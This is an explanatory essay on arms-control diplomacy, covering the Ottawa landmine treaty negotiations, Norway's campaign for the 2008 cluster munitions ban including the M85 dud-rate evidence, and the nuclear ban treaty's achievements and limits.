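Restricting the vote in this way kept out governments that opposed any ban, but not those that accepted a ban in principle and wanted exceptions. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments. The two-thirds rule protected against these because the Austrian text was already on the table and any change to it needed a two-thirds majority. With all 90 participants voting, 31 could block a change. By Velin's list, 26 of the participants were African states, including badly mined countries such as Angola and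 Mozambique. These states had agreed to resist exceptions, so they needed only five more votes to block one.

The Oslo conference never voted. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and the delegates who assisted him judged what the majority wanted and moved on. This worked because an outnumbered government knew it would lose a vote. It would have been much harder under a consensus rule.

In a Human Rights Watch retrospective, a campaigner recalls fearing that many small amendments would ruin the treaty, but says it became stronger instead. Some provisions did become stronger. The conference extended the ban to improvised devices that work like anti-personnel mines, and it required members to help mine victims if they were able to. But it also gave states longer to destroy their stocks and rejected a Swiss proposal to make members prosecute people who used mines.

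### What the United States asked for

On 18 August, two weeks before the talks opened, the United States announced that it would take full part. Its first main demand was an exception for Korea, where it kept mines along the border to slow a North Korean invasion. The second was a delay of nine years, according to The Irish Times' *US refuses to sign landmine ban treaty*. The third concerned American anti-tank systems, which scatter small anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers clearing them. Salon (1997) reported that the United States also asked for the right to leave the treaty after six months if attacked.

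The United States argued that its anti-tank demand was about equal treatment. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not American ones. The treaty exempted anti-handling devices, which were fitted to a mine to protect it, but the American munitions were separate mines. American negotiators proposed counting them as anti-handling devices if they lay "near" an anti-tank mine. Another negotiator told Velin that this was like painting the word "dog" on the side of a cow, and others asked what "near" meant.

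Most participants thought that any exception would undermine the whole treaty, and countries with mines in their own soil felt this most strongly. They also doubted that weakening the text for the United States would bring in the other large holders of mines. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future. The conference considered letting any state postpone its obligations for a set period, but dropped the idea because the Americans said the version on offer was not enough for them to join early.

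Canada was less firm than its partners. Axworthy had said publicly that "transitional measures" for Korea were possible. Near the end of the conference, Chrétien called Clinton late at night to suggest that the United States drop every demand except a long delay, and Canada supported giving the Americans more time. Valerie Warmington, the chair of Mines Action Canada and a member of the Canadian delegation, told her colleagues in Ottawa about this, and they issued a press release accusing Canada of "selling out" the treaty.

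The United States withdrew rather than force a vote it expected to lose, and Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign. He had pressed the Pentagon to accept the treaty but would not overrule his military chiefs, who were united against it, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*. That day he also promised to find alternatives to anti-personnel mines by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. The conference adopted the text the next day.

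The treaty's withdrawal terms were nearly the opposite of what Washington had wanted. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. Five Eastern European members announced in the spring of 2025 that they would leave (Axworthy and Arbour, 2025).

### What the refusal cost

The Spokesman-Review reported that the treaty now had almost none of the world's major producers and users of mines. Russia, India and Pakistan had attended the Oslo talks only as observers, and China had not attended. Wurst reports an estimate that the United States held about 14 million mines. Senator Patrick Leahy, the leading supporter of a ban in Congress, said there would be no worldwide ban until the United States signed, because no other government could do as much to bring in reluctant states or punish violators.

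If the delegates were right about China and Russia, however, the refusal kept out only one large possessor, the United States, and perhaps a few states that followed its lead. Most American allies still signed. Australia, Germany and Spain had been willing to accept some of the American demands, and Japan had wanted a delay, but all four signed in December. Japan's foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, had said it made no sense to pay for mine clearance in Cambodia and then reject the treaty.

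By the usual count, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it immediately. The Human Rights Watch account credits much of the turnout to the Nobel Peace Prize, which Williams and the campaign won in October. It notes that 89 states had adopted the text in September and that campaigners had mostly hoped just to keep those. The prize probably helped, but on 3 November, weeks after the announcement, the Prime Minister's Office still expected no more than 100 signatories. Some governments evidently decided very late. The death on 31 August of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, had also drawn much attention to the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

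### Who deserves the credit

The campaign put the issue on the agenda. A few charities that worked with mine victims and cleared mines launched it in 1992, and by 1997 it included more than 1,000 organisations in 54 countries. It wrote its own draft treaty, and Austria used parts of it. The campaign was officially an observer at Oslo, but at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) had put a campaigner on their delegations. Some of these campaigners negotiated for their governments on aid to mined countries. Governments gained expertise from people who knew the minefields, but they could not easily back away from their positions in private, as Canada discovered.

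The Red Cross is neutral, so unlike the campaign it did not criticise particular governments, but army officers would talk to it. In 1996 it published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, which found that anti-personnel mines had not played a major part in deciding any of them. Fifty-five current or former officers from 19 countries endorsed the findings. This gave foreign ministries a military argument to use against their own defence ministries. The Red Cross also helped shape the treaty's definition of anti-personnel mines and its rules on clearance.

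Canada set the deadline and took the risk of failure. The deadline surprised campaigners, who had not asked for it, as much as it surprised diplomats. Austria did most of the drafting, and its diplomat Thomas Hajnoczi, who chaired the Vienna meeting, was a central figure throughout, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own history. Norway hosted the final conference and provided the voting rules that kept the text intact. Maslen and Herby, who were there for the Red Cross, credit the skill and determination of South Africa's Selebi for the conference finishing ahead of schedule. South Africa also contributed as a member of the African group, which resisted exceptions more firmly than Canada did. Belgium and Germany each hosted a round of talks.

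Nearly all of these accounts come from people who took part or wanted a ban. However, the Canadian scholars Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver, whom Collins quotes, asked "Who elected the NGOs?" and thought Axworthy relied too much on preaching.

### The case for staying in Geneva

American and Russian officials argued that Canada had chosen the wrong forum. In July 1997 Ralph Earle, a senior American arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that over half its members had not joined the Brussels declaration. He said those states accounted for at least half of the world's population and of its past activity with mines. Talks in Geneva would take longer, but they would reach the governments that made and exported the weapon. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, had said the previous autumn that a ban would be "senseless" without the major producers, and that they were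 unlikely to join a treaty they had not helped to write.

A Canadian senator put much the same objection to Axworthy a week before the signing, according to the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs* (1997). She said that the states with the most mines would not sign, and that a UN forum might have put more pressure on them. Axworthy agreed that leaving the UN forum had been a "judgment call", but said the talks were heading for a "dead end" because the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, its negotiations typically took 15 to 30 years, and a couple of countries had wanted to stall. He added that Canada could still go back to Geneva, in a stronger position now that it had a treaty.

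The record of 1997 mostly supports him. By the summer the Conference on Disarmament had not agreed on an agenda for the year. Its only step on mines was to appoint an Australian ambassador to consult members about a possible mandate, and even then the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that nobody would object. Some members refused to discuss mines before nuclear disarmament. But sources close to the Canadian government told Velin that Canada wanted the Conference to stay off the subject until the Ottawa treaty was finished, although it spoke there in favor of taking up mines.

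Lavrov's claim about authorship is also too strong. Wurst points out that China and France joined the NPT more than twenty years after it opened for signature, although neither had helped draft it. That precedent only partly helps the treaty's supporters, because the NPT let both countries keep their nuclear weapons.

The historian David Lenarcic, also quoted by Collins, proposed a middle course in which governments would agree on export controls, shared intelligence and help with clearance. More of the large holders might accept this. Williams and her colleague Stephen Goose answered that consensus would have produced a much weaker document. Velin's sources expected the Conference on Disarmament to ban transfers at most, but it has never negotiated any treaty on mines.

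## How did Norway win a ban on cluster munitions against technical objections?

Norway won a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 by using the method of the Ottawa landmine talks, a standalone process with a deadline. This time, much of the argument was about engineering. Governments that held the weapon claimed that newer models rarely left live explosives behind, and Norway was unusually well placed to check that claim.

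A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. A single attack can release hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Armies value the weapon because it covers a wide area with little ammunition. Bomblets that fail to explode lie on the ground as duds, and many are small enough for a child to pick up.

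Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. According to *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of one type of bomblet, UN clearance staff thought a quarter had failed, which would mean perhaps a million duds. Most were old American models, but some were Israeli M85s, which Norway also owned and many armies considered the most reliable available.

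### Norway's own shells

Norway held 53,000 artillery shells containing bomblets, about 40 per cent of its artillery ammunition. During the Cold War, NATO planners saw such shells as an important defence against the larger Soviet forces they expected to face, and Norway bordered the Soviet Union. Norway therefore had more to give up than Canada had with landmines.

*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history that Norway funded and that draws on more than 90 interviews, describes how Norway changed its mind. In 2001 the Norwegian parliament asked the government to support efforts towards a ban. A year later two jets on a training exercise in Norway dropped cluster bombs that missed their target by about 300 and 400 metres, which infuriated members of parliament. Norway then decided to scrap its air-dropped cluster bombs, but the army insisted that its artillery shells, which it called "cargo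 ammunition", were a different kind of weapon. In 2004 Norway told the CCW that no more than 1 per cent of its bomblets could fail, whatever the weather or terrain.

This position became harder to defend from 2005, when an ethics council advised Norway's petroleum fund to exclude companies that made key parts of cluster weapons. The government agreed, although its own army still owned such weapons. A new coalition took office that autumn and promised to work for an international ban. In early 2006 Tormod Strand, a television journalist, and Grethe Østern of the charity Norwegian People's Aid established that the army's "cargo ammunition" was cluster munitions. One of the two types contained M85 bomblets under a German name. In June the defence minister suspended use of the munitions until the army had retested them.

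The September tests gave a failure rate of 1.11 per cent for the M85, just over the limit. Ove Dullum, a physicist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, could not reconcile this with reports from Lebanon and went there with Østern in October. He told the head of the UN clearance centre that thorough tests had shown a rate of about 1 per cent. After visiting the sites, he admitted that the true figure was much higher. On 3 November the government extended the suspension until there was an international ban.

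### The CCW's failure in 2006

The CCW's members opened a review conference in Geneva four days later. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Norway did not co-sponsor the proposal because it did not want to be tied to a forum that worked by consensus, where any member could block an agreement. China and Russia had done so a year before, when they rejected a protocol on anti-vehicle mines that the United States had promoted.

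Britain worked out a weaker text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. It provided for one more meeting of experts to discuss how existing law applied to cluster munitions. The conference adopted this text, but Mexico dissociated itself from the result.

The day before the conference closed, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had announced that Norway would host talks on a ban. The head of the American delegation said that going outside the CCW would weaken efforts to develop the laws of war. British diplomats were annoyed because they had just put together a deal that all the major military powers could accept.

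Norway's initiative made some of the largest holders of cluster munitions more flexible, and CCW members spent nearly seven weeks negotiating on the weapons in 2008. They could not agree on a text then or in the next three years.

### From Oslo to Wellington

Norway had hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 49 came. The United States, Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia stayed away and did not join the later negotiations. Norway particularly wanted Britain there because, as Støre later explained, British participation made it harder to call the initiative hostile to NATO. The British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted the invitation in a letter saying that Britain did not want a parallel track to the CCW, with "not" and "parallel" underlined in ink.

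Forty-six governments signed up to a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not. The treaty would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase could mean all cluster munitions or only the worst ones, and Steffen Kongstad, the Norwegian diplomat in charge, deliberately left this open. Germany wanted a definition immediately. Many of the governments present owned bomblets with self-destruct devices, so a definition agreed in Oslo would probably have exempted those weapons.

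The core group was Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), a history of the negotiations, records that the group brought a first draft to Lima in May 2007, where 67 states took part, and a revised one to Vienna in December, where 138 did. Borrie observes that many of the newcomers were developing countries, which cared more about the harm the weapon did than about its military value.

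At Wellington in February 2008, governments that wanted exemptions proposed many amendments, but the core group left its draft unchanged and attached the amendments in a separate document. Eighty-two states adopted a declaration sending both documents to Dublin, with the draft as the basis for negotiation. Only governments that endorsed the declaration could participate fully in Dublin, so those that disliked the draft had to accept that basis if they wanted a full role.

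### The 1 per cent claim

States with newer bomblets wanted to keep them and proposed three ways to limit the ban. Britain suggested banning only bomblets without a fail-safe device, such as a self-destruct fuse. Others would have allowed weapons with a failure rate below 1 per cent. Germany proposed a limit of 1 per cent on "dangerous" duds, meaning those whose fuses had armed. All three proposals depended on test results, or on trust that a self-destruct device worked in combat as it did on a test range.

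The M85 was the obvious weapon to examine because no other self-destructing bomblet had a documented record of use in war. Its main fuse should set it off on impact, and a slow-burning backup should destroy it a few seconds later if the main fuse fails. Dullum and Østern studied it with Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work.

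In Lebanon, the researchers identified 19 places where M85s had fallen and analysed six in detail. A clearance team from Norwegian People's Aid searched four of the six on and below the surface. The researchers counted the duds and used the empty casings, base parts and craters to work out how many shells had landed. Each shell carried 49 bomblets, so they could calculate a failure rate at the three sites where enough evidence survived.

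| | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norwegian test, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly. At the third site, this excluded 43 duds from three such shells. Counting them would have doubled the dud rate there to 25 per cent.

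The field evidence covers only three sites and eight shells, and clearance teams knew of the sites only because somebody had found duds there. If some M85 strikes left no duds, nobody would have reported them, and the true average dud rate would be below 10 per cent. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not claim to have found an average for Lebanon.

The results are still hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1 per cent. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. A fault in one shell could damage many bomblets at once, but that would also be a failure of the weapon. Anecdotal evidence from Iraq also suggests a higher rate. Britain assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent when it fired 2,098 M85 shells there in 2003, but a Norwegian bomb disposal expert recalled finding two to four duds per shell, or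 4 to 8 per cent.

### Why the tests misled

The Norwegian range at Hjerkinn is a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors record the time and place of every explosion. Hard ground is ideal for a fuse that works on impact, so the backup self-destruct device was seldom needed. Of the 9,408 M85s fired in 2006, only 35 relied on the device, which worked 26 times and failed nine times. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. The tests therefore showed mainly that the impact fuse worked well on gravel, and revealed little about how the backup would perform in mud, snow or an olive grove.

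The backup fuse could work only if the bomblet had armed first. Arming depended on the spin of the shell and a ribbon that unfurled in the air, and a bomblet damaged as it left the shell might never arm. The two fuses also shared a detonator, so neither could work if it was faulty. In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means both fuses had failed.

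Germany's proposal avoided some of these problems by counting only armed duds. In an example from King and colleagues, if 5,000 bomblets left 350 duds, of which 35 were armed, the failure rate would be 7 per cent but the "dangerous" rate only 0.7 per cent, and the weapon would pass. To test whether unarmed duds were safe, Norwegian scientists then tumbled them in cement mixers for up to half an hour, imitating rough handling and transport. They had expected none to explode, but 18 of 93 M85s did.

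Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent would leave many duds. A common type of rocket launcher carries 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, so one full load would leave about 77 duds. At the same rate, all the bomblets fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000.

The study came out in December 2007, the month of the Vienna conference. Its effect on the talks is hard to isolate because delegates had already seen some of the evidence. The head of the UN clearance centre in Lebanon had shown pictures of the duds to CCW delegates in September 2006, and Østern had shown delegates in Oslo a film of unexploded M85s in a Lebanese field. Borrie finds that during 2007 the burden of proof shifted to the states that wanted exemptions. The study gave opponents of those exemptions measured failure rates and a mechanical explanation, and defence ministries could not easily dismiss its authors as campaigners.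 The final treaty sets no permitted failure rate, and a self-destruct device alone does not exempt a weapon.

Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study in 2025, after Lithuania left the treaty. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no newer submunition changes the study's main conclusions. The charity has long campaigned for the ban, but it has also cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries.

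### What the treaty counts as a cluster munition

The treaty text published by the United Nations defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts weapons that release only smoke, flares or radar decoys, those designed solely for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. It does not apply to mines.

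The disputed exemption was Article 2(2)(c). It covers weapons designed to avoid both of the problems with cluster munitions, which are their effect over a wide area during an attack and the duds they leave afterwards. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five conditions:

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | M85 artillery shell |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Saturating an area with explosives | 49 |
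| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Small bomblets packed in large numbers | 0.29 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Bomblets that explode wherever they land | No sensor |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Reliance on mechanical or burning fuses | Burning fuse |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Duds that stay live for years | None |

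Dullum devised the weight condition after long discussions with Østern about what a ban could look like. The condition is odd for a treaty on the laws of war, but it is easy to check and hard to evade. The submunitions in an M85 shell weigh about 14 kilograms in total, so a shell with the same payload could carry only three that weighed more than 4 kilograms each. The limit on the number of submunitions matters more for larger rockets and aircraft bombs, which can carry far more weight.

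The last two conditions work together. The self-destruct mechanism should blow up a submunition that has not found a target. If that fails, the self-deactivating feature should disable the submunition once an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. A dud would still contain explosive, but it should be less likely to go off when someone moves it.

The weapons exempt from the ban are mostly artillery shells for destroying tanks. Germany's SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS each release two submunitions, which search the ground for a vehicle as they descend. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors, but it does not qualify for the exemption because it releases 40 small warheads, each weighing less than 4 kilograms. Norway's petroleum fund and a Belgian law of 2006 had already made similar exceptions for advanced anti-tank weapons.

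The exemption is open to an objection that its opponents had used against the M85. King and colleagues point out that sensor-fused weapons are too expensive, and stocks too small, to fire enough of them to prove a low failure rate. Negotiators accepted these weapons because of their design, without good evidence of how often they fail. The limit of nine submunitions per weapon at least keeps the possible number of duds very low.

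### Britain's reversal and Article 21

Delegates from 107 states negotiated the final text in Dublin from 19 to 30 May 2008. Britain had hoped to keep two types of cluster munition, its M85 artillery shells and a helicopter rocket. The rocket carried nine submunitions, which was within the treaty's limit, but they were far too light and had no sensors.

On 28 May the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those it had in service. The conference president presented a complete text the same day, and delegates accepted it. Several things had weakened the case for keeping the weapons. Britain's M85s had failed 2.3 per cent of the time in its own tests, and its development minister, Hilary Benn, had questioned the policy since 2006. As the conference opened, retired British commanders called for a ban in a letter to *The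 Times*. Britain and other American allies had also obtained a concession on military operations with states outside the treaty.

They wanted it because Article 1, in the text published by the UK government, forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. The United States was not going to join, so a British or Canadian officer who helped plan a NATO operation might break the treaty, and perhaps commit a crime at home, if American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs.

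Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly ask for their use when they alone control the choice of weapon. They must also encourage other states to join the convention and do their best to discourage those states from using cluster munitions.

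Campaigners saw the clause allowing joint military operations with non-members as the worst part of the treaty. They feared that governments would use it to justify helping an ally's cluster attacks, for instance by refuelling its bombers or storing its weapons on their soil. They also noted that members of the landmine treaty had fought alongside American forces for years without such a clause, although that treaty prohibits assistance in much the same words. Supporters replied that soldiers needed legal certainty and that many NATO governments would not have joined without the clause. They also saw a real gain in the requirement that members discourage their allies from using cluster munitions.

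Members still disagree about whether the treaty permits foreign stockpiles on their territory, and its text can be read either way. Norway's technical knowledge helped little here because the dispute was about alliances and criminal liability.

All 107 states adopted the treaty on 30 May, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

### What Norway's knowledge rested on

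Because Norway owned M85 bomblets, it could fire thousands of them on its own range, publish the results and compare them with the bomblet's performance in Lebanon. As with Canada, ownership also helped politically, because Norway had already suspended the use of its own shells. It had an answer ready for armies that asked what they would use instead. *Cluster weapons* (Dullum 2008) examined the weapon's military value and the alternatives. The foreign ministry sponsored the report, and Dullum's institute issued it in the month of the Wellington conference.

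But owning the weapon had also misled Norwegian officials for years. They trusted the 1 per cent figure because it came from their own army and suppliers. Outsiders did much to correct them. Richard Moyes of the British charity Landmine Action obtained Britain's 2.3 per cent result through a freedom of information request, and warned Norwegian officials before their 2006 tests that a test range could not reproduce wartime conditions.

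The evidence from Lebanon did most to discredit the 1 per cent claim, and collecting it required trained clearance teams, access to the sites and people who understood fuses. A government that owned no cluster munitions could have paid for the same survey, although it would have had to rely on other countries for test results to compare with the findings.

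## What did the nuclear ban treaty achieve without any nuclear-armed state?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) binds 75 states to a complete ban on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. Its founders borrowed heavily from the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Some states that owned those weapons joined the bans, whereas none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the TPNW negotiations in 2017 or has joined the treaty since.

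### From Oslo to New York

Norway opened the process in March 2013 with a conference in Oslo on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, a subject that arms control talks rarely covered. Delegates from 127 states heard from doctors, scientists and relief workers, and the chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the survivors of even one detonation. Governments without warheads could understand this evidence, and they had a stake in it because fallout crosses borders. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT stayed away.

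Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, where its chairman called for a binding treaty. Austria hosted a third in Vienna that December. The 158 states taking part now included the United States and Britain, and they had no chance of agreeing on a ban. Austria therefore promised in its own name to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and invited other governments to endorse the promise. The gap was that global treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones. Eventually 127 states endorsed this Humanitarian Pledge, which gave supporters of a ban a good idea of how many votes to expect.

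In 2015 Mexico led a General Assembly resolution that created a working group on disarmament, open to every state and subject to the Assembly's voting rules. Thailand chaired its 2016 meetings in Geneva, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted. Some governments wanted a full disarmament convention with a timetable and inspections, but that would need the nuclear-armed states' cooperation. Most preferred to ban the weapons first and settle the details of elimination when one of them was ready to disarm. In August Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, unexpectedly called for a vote on the group's report, which recommended starting negotiations in 2017. The report passed by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions.

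Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa formed the core group that took this recommendation to the General Assembly. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper asking them to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay out of any talks that followed. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided over four weeks of negotiations in New York between March and July 2017. This was a UN conference, so any member state could attend, but none could block a text that had two-thirds support. The core group therefore did not need the entry conditions that had protected the landmine treaty at Oslo. Most opponents stayed away anyway. The only NATO member to take part was the Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed for it to attend. On 7 July, 122 states voted for the treaty, the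 Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they would never join.

### What members give up

Most of the treaty's members had already promised in the NPT not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, so their new obligations mainly concern other countries' weapons. Article 1, reprinted in Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), prohibits members from letting another state station nuclear weapons on their territory. It also forbids them to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, including threatening to use the weapons. In 1961 Ireland had not felt able to ask states to refuse an ally's nuclear weapons, but in 2017 it helped write a treaty that requires members to refuse them.

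The TPNW's wording on assistance comes from the mine and cluster munition treaties, but it has no equivalent of the clause that lets members of the cluster munitions ban fight alongside states outside it. Most of the NATO governments that obtained that clause in 2008 were absent from the 2017 TPNW negotiations.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The treaty also settles that question for its members by banning use even then. It does not bind states outside it, however, and the United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would reject any claim that it had become customary law. Many members have been slow to pass laws to carry it out. According to Norwegian People's Aid, only Ireland and Niue had put all ten of the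 treaty's main prohibitions into national legislation by the end of 2025.

### Rules for dismantling weapons that no member has

Critics doubted that states without warheads could write rules for checking that another state had destroyed its warheads. An inspector has to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one, and then establish that the state has not hidden others. The Dutch government cited inadequate verification as one of its reasons for voting against the treaty.

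Supporters answered that detailed rules would be guesswork until negotiators knew which state was disarming and what it had. South Africa's disarmament supported their argument. It dismantled its six weapons before telling anyone, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checked production records and visited the sites, without any treaty chapter written for the purpose. But South Africa had few weapons and cooperated fully, so its example offers little guidance on how to check an arsenal of thousands.

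The negotiators set out each state's duties and left the inspection methods for later. The duties depend on a state's position when it joins:

| Position on joining | Main duties | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 but has already destroyed them | Let an international authority verify that the programme has ended, and accept IAEA inspections broad enough to detect undeclared work | Inspection agreement in force within 18 months |
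| Still has nuclear weapons | Take them out of operational status at once, submit a plan for destroying them, and accept the same inspections | 60 days for the plan and ten years for destruction |
| Hosts another state's weapons | Have them removed | 90 days |

Members set the ten-year and 90-day limits at their first meeting, in 2022.

Article 4(6), reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires members to designate a "competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate disarmament plans and verify them. If they have not done so when a nuclear-armed state joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting. Members can add protocols on verification later.

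The treaty's scientific advisers argue that its inspections could differ from those in agreements between rivals, because a state that joins has committed to giving up all its nuclear weapons and should cooperate closely. That is reasonable for a government that has truly changed its mind, but a rival deciding whether to disarm at the same time would still want proof that nothing was hidden. The treaty does not yet have a procedure for providing that proof.

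States also disagreed about inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. Article 3 requires a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, under which inspectors account for all of a country's declared nuclear material. It does not require the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for secret nuclear work. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the higher standard. Brazil, a core group member that enriches uranium, has never accepted the protocol.

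Neither the NPT nor the TPNW requires its members to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The TPNW goes slightly further than the NPT because a member that had the protocol in force when the treaty took effect in January 2021 may not drop it. According to the lists in the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, 53 of the 74 states that had joined the TPNW by the end of 2025 had the protocol in force. Most of the other 21 are small states with little or no nuclear material.

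### Norway and its allies

Norway hosted the first conference but voted against starting negotiations and boycotted them, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Norway*. This was partly because a conservative-led government that was less enthusiastic about the initiative took office in October 2013. But Norway still did not join the treaty after Jonas Gahr Støre, who had announced the Oslo conference as foreign minister, became prime minister in 2021.

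Støre's government changed Norway's approach. Its coalition agreement made Norway the first NATO country to say it would observe a meeting of the treaty's members, according to Progressive Hub's *Norway breaks with NATO attending prohibition of nuclear weapons meeting*. Norway attended the first two meetings. At the second, in 2023, its delegation said joining the treaty "would be incompatible with our NATO obligations" and that it fully supported NATO's nuclear sharing.

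In March 2025, Norway, Belgium and Germany skipped the third meeting. Kuramitsu's *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (2025) cites a Japanese newspaper in which a NATO diplomat said members had decided to stay away after consulting each other. Albania was the only NATO member to attend, and it left after the first day. That October, Norwegian aircraft joined NATO's annual nuclear strike exercise, according to open sources cited by Norwegian People's Aid.

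Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns for the treaty, disputes the government's legal argument. NATO's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and members have sometimes added footnotes to alliance statements they disagreed with. The group argues that Norway could join the TPNW and stay in NATO if it stated that it did not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons on its behalf, and stopped taking part in nuclear planning and exercises. This may be legally correct, but the political risks are harder to judge because no NATO member has tried it. NATO leaders called nuclear deterrence the "cornerstone of Alliance security" in 2024, and Norway shares a border with Russia.

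Rejecting nuclear weapons has damaged some alliances with nuclear-armed states but not others. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986 after New Zealand barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports. The Philippines, however, has joined the TPNW and remains an American ally, and Kazakhstan has joined and remains a Russian ally. Neither belongs to an alliance that plans nuclear operations jointly, as NATO does. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, joined NATO in 2024 and now opposes the treaty.

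Norway could lead the cluster munitions ban because NATO could manage without its members' cluster munitions and the treaty allowed joint operations with the United States. A nuclear ban would have required Norway to reject a central part of its allies' defence policy. The states that took over from Norway did not have this problem. Austria and Ireland belong to no military alliance, and Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa belong to regional zones that exclude nuclear weapons.

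Norway has since concentrated on disarmament work that its allies can accept. Norway's *3rd Preparatory Committee for Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Treaty Review Conference 2026* (2025), a speech to NPT members, defends nuclear sharing as older than the NPT and consistent with it. Norway and Brazil led efforts to create a UN group of scientists and technical experts on verifying disarmament. The General Assembly approved the group in December 2025, and it should start work in January 2027. Its verification methods could help fill the largest gap in the TPNW, although the experts do not work for that treaty.

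### Has it put pressure on anyone?

States have joined the treaty more slowly than they joined the NPT or the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories when the Review Conference opened, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these are just over half of the 197 states that could join. In Europe 33 of 47 states oppose the treaty, while every African state supports it, at least in UN votes.

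Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms tend to spread quickly once a third of states have adopted them. The TPNW's parties alone are 38 per cent of all states, but the treaty has not spread quickly. In 2025 one state ratified it and one signed it. It also lacks the nuclear-armed states, which are the most critical to its practical goal.

Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use at the start of 2026, 473 more than when the treaty was adopted in 2017. The world total, which includes retired warheads, fell slightly in 2025 to 12,187, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some old ones.

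Supporters expected the treaty to stigmatize nuclear weapons, making them harder to defend in public. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats five months earlier, and campaigners see the treaty's influence in the G20's wording. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had given many governments enough reason to object even without the treaty. More recently the trend has reversed, and politicians in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea have openly discussed whether their countries need nuclear weapons.

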